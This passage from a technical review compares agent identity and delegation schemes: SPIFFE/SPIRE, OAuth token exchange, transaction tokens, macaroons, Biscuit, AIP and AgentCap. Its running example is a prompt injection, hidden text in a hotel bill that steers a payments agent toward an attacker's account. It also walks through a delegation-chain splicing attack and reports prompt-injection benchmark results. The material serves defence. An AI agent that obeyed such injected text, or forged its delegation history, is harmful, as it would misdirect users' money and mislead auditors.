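SPIRE identifies processes, and several agents can share a process. If a single program runs the orchestrator, the receipts agent and the payments agent, all three use the same certificate. The payment service's log would show `caller=expense-service`, as it did with the shared static key. The certificate would be harder to copy than the key, but the investigator still couldn't tell which agent made the request.

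Copies of one agent raise a similar difficulty. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, an article from the networking company Solo.io, explains that in Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines, every copy of a program is usually given the same SPIFFE name. This suits a web service, whose copies all behave alike, but two copies of an agent may behave quite differently because each has its own conversations and memory. The article proposes adding an instance number to each name, but then raises the question of how anyone could write access rules for names that the system generates as it runs.

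Carleton's draft answers this reasonably by attaching permissions to properties such as groups and roles, and using the individual identifier mainly for record-keeping. The investigator can then tell the two receipts agents apart even though one rule covers both.

In Red Hat's demonstration, SPIRE issues certificates to the long-running services, and a separate layer of the application identifies the agents inside them. Every agent has a name, but the platform has checked only the service. An attacker who takes over a process containing three agents could presumably act under any of their names. Naming each agent makes the log more useful, but the agents must run in separate processes to keep one from using another's credentials.

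### What attestation leaves out

According to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, SPIFFE verifies the machine a workload runs on and how the workload got there. It could confirm that the payments agent is running from an approved container image (a packaged copy of the program), but it can't predict what the model will do with the next hotel bill. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating the "container" and not the content. The payments agent could have had a valid certificate, a fresh proof and the right name in the log when it sent £412 to account 2291.

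Some researchers want attestation to cover more. Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, suggest that an issuer could examine evidence about an agent's integrity and its model's training before giving it a credential. Otsuka and colleagues describe tying the identity to a hash of the model's parameters, so that changing the model invalidates the identity. These checks could detect a swapped model, but not the white text in the hotel bill, which changes neither the model nor the program.

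In SPIFFE's defence, it was not designed to judge behaviour. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes it as strictly an authentication system that needs separate tools to decide what a workload may do. Kasselman and colleagues likewise leave permissions to OAuth, in a separate layer.

A more practical limit, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out, is that SPIRE can attest a workload only where the operator knows and controls the infrastructure. Sheffer's review similarly objects that a company may be unable to attest agents it buys or rents from a vendor, or to give them credentials. Carleton's grant could help, because the vendor's platform would vouch for its own agents, but the company would then have to trust the vendor.

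### Agents that live for seconds

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, objects that SPIRE needs dedicated infrastructure and issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents. The objection about speed looks weak. Prakash, who proposes a rival protocol, gives no timings, and SPIRE's helper already has the certificate before the agent starts, so the agent waits only for a local lookup. *Federating Trust Perimeters* adds that SPIRE was made for short-lived workloads, and that after the initial setup one engineer can manage thousands of certificates with a few configuration objects.

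This reply works best when agents share a name. A coding tool that starts a dozen identical workers on one machine can give them all the certificate already stored there. If each worker needs its own name, the system has to register that name and the server has to sign a new certificate before the worker can begin. The companies that most want to tell their agents apart therefore still face some of the delay.

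The work of setting up SPIRE is a stronger objection. Kanoon counts eight to ten components that a company must run together, and cites Defakto's estimate of 6 to 12 months for a small deployment and 12 to 24 for a complex one. Defakto, where Kasselman works, sells a commercial version and benefits if the free one looks difficult. But Defakto's founder previously ran one of the world's largest SPIFFE deployments, so the estimate deserves some weight.

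Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production, and Prakash lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix as SPIFFE users. These large companies can afford specialist engineers. A small firm whose agents all run on one cloud can skip SPIRE and use the identities its cloud provider already issues, at least with services that accept them.

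## The central view: a token service carries the user's authority at each step

A workload certificate can show the payment service that its caller is the payments agent, but not that the agent is working for Alice. With token exchange, an agent returns the token it received to the token service at each handoff and gets a new one that identifies both Alice and the agent. The IETF published the method in January 2020 as RFC 8693, for ordinary web services that call one another.

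### Token exchange on Alice's claim

Alice signs in to the expense assistant and approves its request for access, which gives the orchestrator a token with her authority. Getting that authority to the payment service then takes two exchanges:

1. The orchestrator sends the token service Alice's token and its own credential, and asks for a token to use with the payments agent. The new token has Alice as its subject and the orchestrator as the actor.
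2. The orchestrator passes this token to the payments agent, along with the request to repay £412.
3. The payments agent sends the token service the token it has just received and its own credential.
4. The token service checks both, applies its policy and issues a token for the payment service.
5. The payments agent calls the payment service with the new token.

The request in step 3 looks like this, in simplified form:

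```
subject_token   the token from the orchestrator    (whose authority)
actor_token     the payments agent's credential    (who will use it)
audience        payment-service                    (where)
scope           payments:create                    (for what)
```

The token that comes back contains:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": {
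    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "expense-orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` always identifies the current actor. If the payments agent passed the job to another agent, the new agent's name would go in the outer `act`, and the other two names would each move one level in.

The result depends heavily on choices that Jones and colleagues leave to whoever runs the token service. Without an actor token, delegation is impossible and the payments agent gets a token that names only Alice, as in the second log line. Even with an actor token, the service's policy determines whether the new token includes both names. A company can therefore use token exchange everywhere and still have no agents named in its logs.

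The standard also lets the company decide whether an agent must prove its identity when it asks for an exchange. If the company doesn't require this, someone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

Scope needs similar care. A request can list several permissions and several services, and the new token then covers every combination:

$$\text{rights} = \text{scopes} \times \text{services}.$$

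If the payments agent asked for `read` and `create` at both the receipts store and the payment service, it would get four rights, including the right to create receipts. The standard does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. An exchange also does not cancel the old token, which normally stays valid until it expires.

### Whether token exchange records the chain

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states that token exchange doesn't record the lineage of a delegation across several hops. Read literally, this is wrong, because Section 4.1 of the token exchange standard describes the nested `act` fields as a "history trail" from the original request to the current actor. The draft also describes this nesting elsewhere.

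A narrower version of their complaint is fair. The nested fields are optional and hold only identities. They don't show what each agent was allowed to do or when it received that authority, and no agent signs its own step. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) describe the problem more accurately in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, where they say that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending and validating the path.

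### Transaction tokens inside one organisation

A request may pass through a dozen internal services, and exchanging tokens at each one would be slow. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a single exchange at the start. The service at the edge of the company's network trades Alice's access token for one that describes this particular transaction. Every internal service then checks the new token's signature and passes the token on unchanged. The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the draft, which expects these tokens to last minutes at most and gives a six-minute token as its main example.

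A field called `tctx` holds details that must not change along the way. In the draft's example of a share purchase, these include the ticker symbol and the quantity. The token service can also add values that it works out itself. For an expense claim, it could look up Alice's bank account in her personnel file and write the number into `tctx` before any agent opened the hotel bill. The payment service could then refuse to pay account 2291 regardless of what the receipts agent wrote. The total is harder to protect, because nobody knows it until an agent has read the receipts. The draft allows a replacement token with added values, so the total could be added later, but a doctored bill may already have changed it by then.

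Transaction tokens are bearer tokens, so someone who copies one can replay it inside the company until it expires. Each has a unique number, and a service can refuse a number it has seen before, but this is difficult when several copies of the service run without a shared record. The draft forbids services from accepting a transaction token as proof of who is calling, so the payments agent still needs its workload credential.

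The basic token names the workload that requested it, in the `req_wl` field, but not the workloads that later pass it on. If the orchestrator requests the token and hands it to the payments agent, the payment service has to identify the payments agent from the connection. The token service can replace a token partway through a transaction. When it does, the draft requires it to preserve the chain of workloads that requested tokens, but doesn't specify how.

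Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, an individual proposal, fills in some of this. When the payments agent receives the orchestrator's token, it should ask for a replacement before it calls anyone else. The replacement would include:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "expense-orchestrator" },
  "agentic_ctx": {
    "current_actor": "payments-agent",
    "originator": "expense-orchestrator",
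    "chain_metadata": {
      "hop_count": 2,
      "min_assurance_level": "low"
    }
  }
}
```

The last field is optional. A company that uses it gives each agent a rating, and the token keeps the lowest rating in the chain:

$$a_{\min} = \min(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n).$$

A request that begins with an unverified outside agent therefore keeps its low rating even when a trusted internal agent completes it. This is meant to prevent an abuse that Raut calls "identity laundering".

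In ordinary token exchange, the outer `act` field identifies the current actor, but in Raut's tokens it never changes. A payment service written for ordinary token exchange would therefore wrongly attribute this payment to the orchestrator. McGuinness (2026) makes a more general complaint in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Raut's design also brings back a call to the token service for each agent, which is much of what transaction tokens were supposed to avoid.

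### When the payment service belongs to someone else

An outside payment provider has its own token service and won't normally accept tokens from Alice's company. Identity chaining connects the two, as DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, explains:

1. The payments agent gives its token to the company's token service and asks for a grant addressed to the provider.
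2. The company's token service returns a short-lived signed grant.
3. The payments agent presents the grant to the provider's token service.
4. The provider's token service checks the grant and issues an access token of its own.

The draft by Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026) is the most mature proposal for carrying a user's authority between organisations. By August 2026 it had passed technical approval and was waiting for the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication as a standard.

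DeCock, who works for the token-service vendor Duende, writes that the provider then knows who originally authorised the request and what they were allowed to do. That seems optimistic for a chain of agents. Liu and colleagues point out that identity chaining doesn't define a format for passing these details from one token service to another. The two companies still have to agree on whether the grant lists the orchestrator, and in which field.

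Alice's company may also prefer to leave the orchestrator out of the grant. DeCock describes a related draft for requests that start with a transaction token. Under this draft, the company's token service removes internal details before it issues the grant. The provider would learn that the company vouches for a payment on Alice's behalf, but perhaps not which agents handled it, so an investigator would need both companies' logs.

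A second design, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), starts from Alice's login at work. Her company's identity provider, where she signs in, turns proof of that login into a grant for the payment provider's token service, which turns the grant into an access token. In a March 2026 message to the OAuth working group, which Chiradeep (2026) quotes in full, Lombardo described the design as mostly two token exchanges in which each token service assesses the risk itself.

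ID-JAG's main attraction is that the company keeps control after the first approval. The draft advises the payment provider's token service not to issue a refresh token, the kind of credential that made the Drift theft so useful. When the access token expires, the agent presents its grant again, and when the grant expires it has to go back to the identity provider, which can refuse. (The agent may still hold a refresh token from the identity provider itself, so something long-lived can remain, but Alice's company can withdraw that one.)

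MCP's authorization rules cover one connection at a time. Under the November 2025 version of the specification, an agent must name the MCP server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other recipient. The server also must not forward the agent's token to the service behind it, and must use a separate token for that call. These rules prevent a token that Alice approved for one server from working at several. But authorization is optional in MCP, and the core specification doesn't define how the second token should identify Alice or the earlier agents. An MCP server could therefore follow the rules and still send the payment service a request that doesn't identify who began it.

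### Whether earlier agents should count

Under the standard, the earlier actors in a token are "informational only", so the payment service must not consider them when it decides on access.

Suppose Alice's company wants to block any payment if an agent that reads outside email held the user's authority at an earlier step. Under the standard, the payment service can't use the nested `act` fields to enforce this rule. The token service probably can, because it has discretion over what to issue. It could refuse the exchange or grant a smaller scope, which the payment service could then enforce.

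Critics argue that the restriction doesn't match what people do. Chiradeep's *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, posted to the OAuth working group in February 2026, argues that auditors will rely on any identity data that reaches a log. A company may also want its policy engine, the program that evaluates access rules, to use the chain to check whether a human started the request or how many agents have handled it since.

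The argument about audits is sound, but it isn't an objection to the rule, which limits only access decisions. A history trail is presumably there for someone to read afterwards, so auditors who rely on it are using it as intended, and it matters a good deal whether the names are true. However, a policy engine that counts nested `act` fields and refuses a request after five hops is breaking the rule. Raut avoids this conflict by putting the hop count and originating agent in a separate field, which services are supposed to evaluate.

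It is unclear how many systems break the rule today. The February paper says many implementations are likely vulnerable because of the practical need for such checks, but it gives no count.

### Delegation chain splicing

The paper's main claim is that an honest token service can be made to sign a false history. Suppose that Bob runs payroll at Alice's company, and that his requests go through a payroll agent with permission to pay large sums. An attacker takes over the expense orchestrator, which holds a valid token with Alice's authority, and finds the payroll agent's credential in a shared log. The attacker sends both to the token service:

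```
subject_token   Alice's authority, with the orchestrator as actor    valid
actor_token     the payroll agent's credential                       valid
```

The token service verifies each signature and returns:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payroll-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "expense-orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The new signature is genuine, and Alice and both agents exist. But the payroll agent has only ever worked for Bob, and it took no part in this request. The token service followed the standard, which doesn't require it to check that the two tokens come from the same task.

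If the attacker also controls the payroll agent, they can get the credential a second way, by having that agent log in normally and give its own token to the orchestrator. The paper treats this as the same attack, but the resulting token is arguably accurate, since the orchestrator did pass Alice's authority to the payroll agent. However, nobody permitted it to do so. A better record would expose the first version of the attack, but stopping the second requires checking who may delegate to whom.

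According to *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, the attack works only if all five of these conditions hold:

- The system uses nested `act` fields for chains of more than one step.
- An attacker controls or coerces an agent that takes part in several chains.
- That agent can submit a subject token from one chain with an actor token from elsewhere.
- The token service doesn't check that the two belong together.
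- Some service or auditor uses the history for more than plain logging.

The second condition is stricter than the attack requires. In the example, the orchestrator took part only in expense claims, and one stolen credential was enough.

The fifth also looks too narrow. Treating the history as "informational only" is an incomplete defence, because the outer `act`, which names the current actor, is also false, and the standard lets services use it in access decisions. If the payment service lets the payroll agent pay larger sums than the payments agent, the attacker gets the higher limit even though the service has correctly ignored the history.

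The paper rates the flaw as critical where systems depend on the chain, but it argues from the text of the standard and reports no test against a running token service. It cited a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Entra ID as a real-world precedent. Lombardo objected that the Entra flaw came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer a token belonged to, and Chiradeep conceded that the connection was weaker than the paper had suggested.

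### The replies, and how far `may_act` helps

The standard already has a field that would block the payroll agent. A token can say who is allowed to act for its subject:

```json
{ "sub": "alice", "may_act": { "sub": "payments-agent" } }
```

If the token service enforces this field, it will refuse the payroll agent's credential. But the field is optional, and token services are not required to enforce it. The check also covers only the agent's identity, so an attacker who has stolen the payments agent's credential from a different claim would pass, because that credential carries the permitted agent's name.

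Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a separate draft about agents acting for users, agreed on the mailing list that there was a gap but saw a practical problem with `may_act`. An orchestrator often doesn't know which agents it will need until it is partway through a task. Listing every candidate in advance would make tokens very large, and a fixed list would prevent a trusted substitute from replacing an agent that fails.

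Lombardo made a similar point but went further, arguing that no single rule can determine when an agent may pass on authority, because agents choose their path as they go. Each token service therefore has to assess the risk itself. Lombardo agreed that the industry needs a standard chain of actors but wanted it in a separate draft. Requiring the chain everywhere would disclose past interactions to services that don't need that information.

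Chiradeep accepted much of this and narrowed the request, asking only that the specifications describe the attacks and give mild guidance where one default is clearly right. To Chiradeep's knowledge, no mainstream token service validates the chain, because nobody told the developers to consider it. The narrower request seems sensible. Lombardo is right that a company running three agents and a bank running thousands need different rules, but both need to know about an attack before they can decide how to handle the risk.

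### Three proposed repairs

A proposal called OIDC-A (OpenID Connect for Agents) has a continuity rule, which *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* recommends adapting. The audience of each step must match the subject of the next:

$$\text{aud}_N = \text{sub}_{N+1}.$$

In the payroll example, the orchestrator's step was addressed to the payments agent, but the payroll agent took the next step, so the chain fails the check. The paper suggests adding `aud` to the nested `act` fields to make this check possible. Under the existing standard, `aud` has no meaning inside `act`, so the check would need a new field or a revised standard.

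On the mailing list, Dissanayaka proposed making a similar comparison during the exchange itself. Chiradeep supported this but found several problems with it. A compromised orchestrator could first ask for a token addressed to the payroll agent, and the names would then match. The token service therefore has to check, when it receives that first request, whether the orchestrator may involve the payroll agent at all. The comparison also fails when a token has no audience, and becomes weak when it has several. Legitimate requests can also fail the comparison if a token addressed to `payments-agent` reaches a copy that calls itself `payments-agent-47`.

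Liu and colleagues propose a separate `delegation_chain` field to accompany `act`. For each handoff, it records who delegated to whom, when they did so, the token service's signature and, optionally, the scope. The delegating agent should sign too. The token service must confirm that the orchestrator's token permits delegation, that the scope hasn't grown and that the receiving agent is genuine. It can also stop and ask for Alice's approval, which the draft recommends for financial transactions and for agents she hasn't approved before.

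This would turn a compromised orchestrator's attempt to involve the payroll agent into an explicit request, which the token service or Alice could refuse. The extra signature alone would add little, because an attacker who controls the orchestrator can sign with its key.

The June 2026 draft has an error in the rule that is supposed to keep the chain continuous. It lists the newest handoff first and requires, for every later entry $i$,

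$$\text{delegator}_i = \text{delegatee}_{i-1}.$$

In the draft's own example, A delegates to B and B delegates to C. Entry 0 is B to C and entry 1 is A to B, so the rule requires A to equal C, and a service that followed it would reject the example. The rule should instead require the delegatee of entry 1 to equal the delegator of entry 0, since both are B. The error is easy to correct, but it suggests that nobody had run the check on the example.

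Token size is a more lasting problem. Each handoff adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five handoffs add 2.5 to 5 KB, and many web proxies reject headers over 8 KB. The draft recommends a limit of five hops. It also allows a token to carry only a link to the chain, which then takes another call to fetch. The draft currently handles only straight chains, not cases where two paths meet at the same agent.

Prasad and colleagues offer six formats, which vary in how much of the chain a service can see. A token may reveal the full chain, a subset of it or only the current actor. This partly addresses Lombardo's concern about disclosure. The formats also differ in whether the chain is declared or verified. This matters because a service that sees a chain without signed evidence for the earlier steps has to trust the latest issuer to have preserved the chain faithfully, as *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026),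 a companion to McGuinness's individual draft, points out.

None of these repairs is a finished standard, and they are competing with many other proposals. DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts before the OAuth working group. In the meantime, a company can have its token service log every exchange and compare incoming chains with that log, as the February paper also suggests. If agents have to authenticate, the log would record the expense orchestrator submitting the payroll agent's credential, which should make an investigator suspicious.

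### One place for policy, and a call at every step

A token service is useful largely because it lets Alice's company decide in one place which agents may act for employees, what they may do and for how long. If the company stops trusting the payments agent, it changes one policy and the agent gets no more tokens. Tokens already issued are harder to revoke. Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation whether revoking one token also revokes the tokens derived from it.

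Adoption is also fairly easy for teams that already use OAuth. An agent only needs to make web requests and read JSON, and some token services, including Duende's, already support exchange. Chiradeep argued that stricter checks could be added to the token service without changing the agents that call it. However, a product may accept exchange requests but never write a nested `act` field or enforce `may_act`, so a buyer who cares about provenance should ask about both.

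The drawback is that the system depends on one server. An attacker who controls that server's signing key can produce a token for any employee, with any history. Login systems carried a similar risk before agents, but here the same key also authenticates the evidence an investigator would use. Signatures from the delegating agents would make some forgeries detectable, provided that services require them.

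Each handoff also has to wait for the token service to reply. Chiradeep lists this delay among the drawbacks of checking every delegation, along with the difficulty of working offline. A team could avoid most of the calls by using one transaction token for the whole request, but it would then lose the record of each agent unless it added replacements like Raut's. An outage is worse than a delay. People who log in once in the morning may not notice if the login server fails at noon. But if every handoff needs a new token, an outage of the token service stops Alice's claim at the next handoff, even though all the agents and the payment service are still running.

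## The capability view: each agent narrows the authority it passes on

If the token service goes down, Alice's claim stops because the orchestrator can't make a narrower token for the payments agent on its own. Supporters of capability tokens think a token should carry authority that any holder can narrow without contacting a server, but that no holder can widen.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) take this view in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They object to agents handing raw API keys or open MCP sessions to sub-agents, and suggest a "delegation capability token" instead. In their example, an agent with access to a Google Drive server makes a token that only allows reading one project folder. The next agent can restrict the token further before passing it on. They offer this as an illustration and haven't built it. Prakash has built something similar,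 the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), and criticises OAuth for letting only the token service narrow a token.

The idea is older than AI agents. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2014) describes a program that gives a client limited access to somebody else's service. The program can forward the client's requests or get a more limited credential from the service each time, but both options add delay. A macaroon lets the program make the limited credential itself.

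### Why a macaroon's restrictions stay in place

A macaroon is a bearer token with an identifier, a list of restrictions (called caveats) and one signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that computes a short string from a secret key and a message. Only someone with the key can compute the string, and the key can't be worked out from the string.

Suppose the payment service issues a macaroon to the orchestrator. It chooses a secret root key $K$ and an identifier $id$, and computes the first signature:

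$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id).$$

To add a restriction $c_i$, a holder uses the current signature as the key:

$$s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

If the orchestrator adds two restrictions, it sends the payments agent $id$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $s_2$, but not $s_0$ or $s_1$. The payments agent can use $s_2$ to add another restriction. It can't remove $c_2$, because a macaroon without $c_2$ needs the signature $s_1$, and the agent would have to invert HMAC to get it. It can't change the text of $c_2$ for the same reason.

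The payment service looks up $K$, recomputes the whole chain and compares the result with $s_2$. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction, so a holder gains nothing by adding a looser one. If the macaroon already limits payments to £412, a new line that allows £1,000 has no effect.

None of this narrows the orchestrator's own macaroon. If the orchestrator forwards it by mistake, the payments agent gets all the authority that macaroon grants.

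The design's weakness is that checking a macaroon takes the same key as making one. Anyone with $K$ can compute a valid signature for any list of restrictions, including an empty list. Suppose Alice's company wants one macaroon to work at both the receipts store and the payment service, and gives $K$ to both. An attacker who breaks into the receipts store can then forge unlimited authority to make payments. Prakash objects that this makes every verifier a potential forger. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that only the service that issued a macaroon should check it. This rule does little harm when a service guards its own resources, since the payment service can already pay anyone. But it works poorly for a company with a dozen services, and it prevents the payments agent from checking a macaroon before starting work.

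Macaroons can also require approval from somebody else. For example, the orchestrator could add a restriction that the finance department's approval service must agree to the payment. The orchestrator picks a fresh key and encrypts one copy for the approval service, along with the condition to check. It encrypts another copy under the macaroon's current signature, which the payment service can recompute. If the approval service agrees, it uses the fresh key to sign a second, short-lived macaroon, and the payments agent presents both. The payment service decrypts its copy of the key and checks the approval, without having dealt with the approval service before.

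Macaroon restrictions seem able to express time limits and budgets, although Prakash also argues that they are too simple to do so. The original macaroon paper uses time limits and numeric ranges in its main example and lets each service define its own restrictions. The drawback is that two services may not understand each other's restrictions.

### Biscuit, and a ten-minute token for Alice's claim

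Biscuit is a token format that keeps the narrowing and replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. Eclipse Biscuit began at the hosting company Clever Cloud and is now a project of the Eclipse Foundation. A token is a list of blocks. The signature on each block $B_i$ also covers the public key that will verify the next block:

$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_i,\ B_i \,\|\, pk_{i+1}),$$

where $sk_i$ is a private key and $pk_i$ is the matching public key. On Alice's claim it would work like this:

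1. The token service publishes its root public key, $pk_0$. It creates a fresh key pair, signs block 0 together with $pk_1$, and puts the private key $sk_1$ in the token.
2. The orchestrator writes its restrictions in block 1 and creates another key pair. It signs the block and $pk_2$ with $sk_1$, then replaces $sk_1$ in the token with $sk_2$.
3. The payment service uses $pk_0$ to check block 0, which gives it a trustworthy copy of $pk_1$. It uses that key to check block 1.

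The payments agent can't cut the token back to block 0, because it would need $sk_1$ to make the shorter token valid. The payment service checks the whole chain with $pk_0$, which can't be used to sign anything, so any number of services can verify tokens without being able to forge them. A holder can also seal a token by replacing the last private key with a signature made with that key, so that nobody can add another block.

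Restrictions are written in a version of Datalog, a small logic language. A token that lets the payments agent make one kind of payment, for ten minutes, could contain:

```
block 0   right("payments", "create");
          check if payee("acct-7730");
          check if amount($a), $a <= 100000;

block 1   check if amount(41200);
          check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-05T09:25:00Z;
```

The token service writes block 0 at the start. It fills in Alice's account number from her personnel file, as it could with a transaction token, and adds the company's £1,000 ceiling in pence. The orchestrator adds block 1 at 09:15, once it has a total. A request to pay account 2291 then fails the payee check.

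If the orchestrator had chosen the payee, it might have copied account 2291 from the summary into block 1, and the token would then have authorised the theft with a valid signature. Narrowing helps only if the values come from a source the attacker can't write to. The total has no such source, so only the ceiling protects it.

A holder also can't add new rights. If the payments agent appended a line granting access to payroll, the service would ignore it, because Biscuit evaluates the service's own rules against the first block. Tokens also stay small. In the documentation's example, adding one check increases a token from 249 to 385 bytes.

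However, a token for "£412 to Alice" doesn't limit the payments agent to one payment. The agent could repeat the payment until the token expires after ten minutes, and every request would pass. The token doesn't record how often it has been used, so the payment service has to keep a record of the tokens it has already accepted.

For an investigator, the larger gap is that the fresh keys aren't tied to anyone's identity. The signature on block 1 proves that a holder of the token added those restrictions, but not that the holder was the orchestrator. Biscuit on its own therefore narrows authority without providing request provenance.

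### AIP: names and purposes in the chain

AIP adds that missing information. For requests with several handoffs it uses Biscuit tokens with three kinds of block:

- An authority block identifies whoever started the request and sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations.
- A delegation block names the agent passing on authority and the agent receiving it, narrows the permissions, and gives a reason for the handoff.
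- A completion block, which is optional, records a hash of the result and what the work cost. The agent that did the work signs it, so by default it is a self-report.

An agent's identifier can be a web address where its public key is published, or the key itself. Using the key itself lets a coding tool that starts a dozen workers give each one its own identity immediately, without SPIRE's registration delay.

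Prakash says each agent signs its delegation block with its own key, but in the worked example the receiving server looks up only the public key of the system that started the request. That key is enough to verify an ordinary Biscuit chain, but not to confirm that the agent named in a later block wrote it. A company that wants to use AIP for its audit trail should check how the software links each signature to an agent's name.

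An agent could also pass its token on unchanged. That adds no block, so it doesn't count towards the delegation limit, and the log would show the agent the token was meant for, not the one that used it. Requiring the caller to prove that it holds the named agent's key would prevent this. AIP relies on short expiry times and encrypted connections to protect against replay.

Prakash wrote AIP in Python and Rust and measured it on one laptop. For a single handoff, AIP uses a simpler signed token, which took 0.049 milliseconds to verify in Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each delegation block in a longer chain added 340 to 380 bytes. A token with five delegations took under a millisecond to verify and was less than 2.5 KB, roughly half the upper estimate for the size of the `delegation_chain` field that Liu and colleagues propose for OAuth.

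Another test used live calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An orchestrator delegated a task to a specialist ten times, and AIP added 2.35 milliseconds on average to a total of about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. Everything except the model ran on the same machine, so the result leaves out most network delay.

These results show that AIP adds little overhead, but not that it's much better than a token service, because Prakash left the comparison with OAuth for later. They also weaken the argument from speed, since if a token exchange took 50 milliseconds, it would add less than 2% to a task that takes 2.75 seconds. A better reason to narrow tokens offline is that it keeps working during an outage.

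AIP also rejected all 600 attempts in a security test, which repeated each of six kinds of attack 100 times: using a tool outside the token's scope, delegating too many times, presenting an expired token, checking against the wrong key, leaving out the reason for a handoff, and altering the token. Repeating a check that should always give the same answer adds little evidence, so this is closer to six tests than 600. Prakash, the paper's only author, designed the protocol, built the software and wrote the attacks.

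An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six attacks. It missed the excess delegation and the blank reason, which break rules that AIP itself introduced. The test usefully confirms that the software enforces its own rules, but no outsiders tried to break it, and none of the attacks involved an agent misusing authority it legitimately had.

### AgentCap and Mandato: narrowing with a gateway

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine delegated tokens with a server that controls every tool call. A policy engine issues a short-lived token for each approved call, and a gateway checks it before passing the call to the tool. An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. If the parent token permits action $a$ on resource $r$, with a budget of $b$ calls, expiry time $e$ and $d$ further delegations, a child token is valid only if

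$$a' = a,\quad r' = r,\quad b' \le b,\quad e' \le e,\quad d' < d.$$

The last condition guarantees that every chain ends, because each handoff uses up at least one of the remaining delegations. Under the conditions on action and resource, an orchestrator that can read a whole folder can't delegate the right to read just one file in it, and would need a separate token for that file. With Biscuit, the orchestrator could add that restriction itself.

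The rule compares each child with its parent, but not with the parent's other children. By itself, it would let an orchestrator with one payment left give three workers one payment each. To prevent that, the gateway would have to keep a count shared between the tokens.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two public sets of tasks in which hidden instructions try to misdirect an agent. The changes with AgentCap switched on were:

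| Test set and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% to 5.09% | 73.61% to 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% to 0% | 75.68% to 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% to 8.63% | 74.10% to 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% to 0% | 72.96% to 65.37% |

The reductions are large, though each figure comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the policies themselves, using the descriptions of the tools and tasks, and froze them before the tests. Even without an attack, the security measures reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points.

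These results provide little evidence about delegation, because both test sets mostly concern one agent and its tools. Much of the protection probably came from a different feature, which rejects a sensitive value, such as a payee, if it appears only in untrusted content. AgentCap would refuse account 2291 for that reason. The evidence on delegation comes from small scenarios in which AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Verifying a chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds.

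*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) applies the same idea using a model of delegation from Italian civil law. A mandate is a signed document that specifies which tools an agent may use, with what values, for how long and for whom. An agent can issue a sub-mandate only if it is at least as strict as the agent's own mandate, and a step that needs human confirmation can't become automatic further down the chain. A proxy in front of the MCP servers enforces these rules. Racioppi has not yet solved how spending quotas should work with delegation, which is the same problem as the three workers with one payment each. The system is still being built, and the paper includes a plan for measuring it but no results.

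### Narrowing offline or at a server

Token exchange can also give the payments agent a narrower token, but the two methods put the work and the trust in different places:

| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow the token | the token service | any holder | any holder, unless sealed |
| Server call at each handoff | yes | no | no |
| What a service needs to check it | usually a public key | the secret root key | a public key |
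| Central record of the handoff | yes, if the token service logs it | no | no |

Offline narrowing gives a firmer guarantee about scope than token exchange, where narrowing depends on the token service having the right policy. With a macaroon or a Biscuit token, no mistake by an intermediate agent can widen what the first issuer granted, provided that the final service applies the token's checks.

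It also prevents the simplest form of delegation chain splicing. An attacker can't take a block from the payroll agent's token and attach it to Alice's, because the signature won't match the key in the block before it. A compromised orchestrator could still write the payroll agent's name into a new block, so a format like AIP has to verify names separately.

The lack of a central record makes an investigator's job harder. A token service can record that the orchestrator requested a token for the payments agent, even if the payments agent never uses it. When the orchestrator narrows a token offline, nobody else knows until the token reaches a service, so a leaked token would leave no trace until someone used it.

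Withdrawing authority is harder as well. A service that checks tokens with only a public key cannot detect that the company stopped trusting the payments agent five minutes ago. Biscuit's documentation says that revocation needs records outside the token. Prakash recommends lifetimes under an hour and lets an agent's identity document point to a list of revoked credentials, but neither version of the software checks the list. OAuth tokens are also hard to revoke once issued, but a token service can refuse the next exchange, whereas an agent with a Biscuit token can keep making narrower copies until the original expires.

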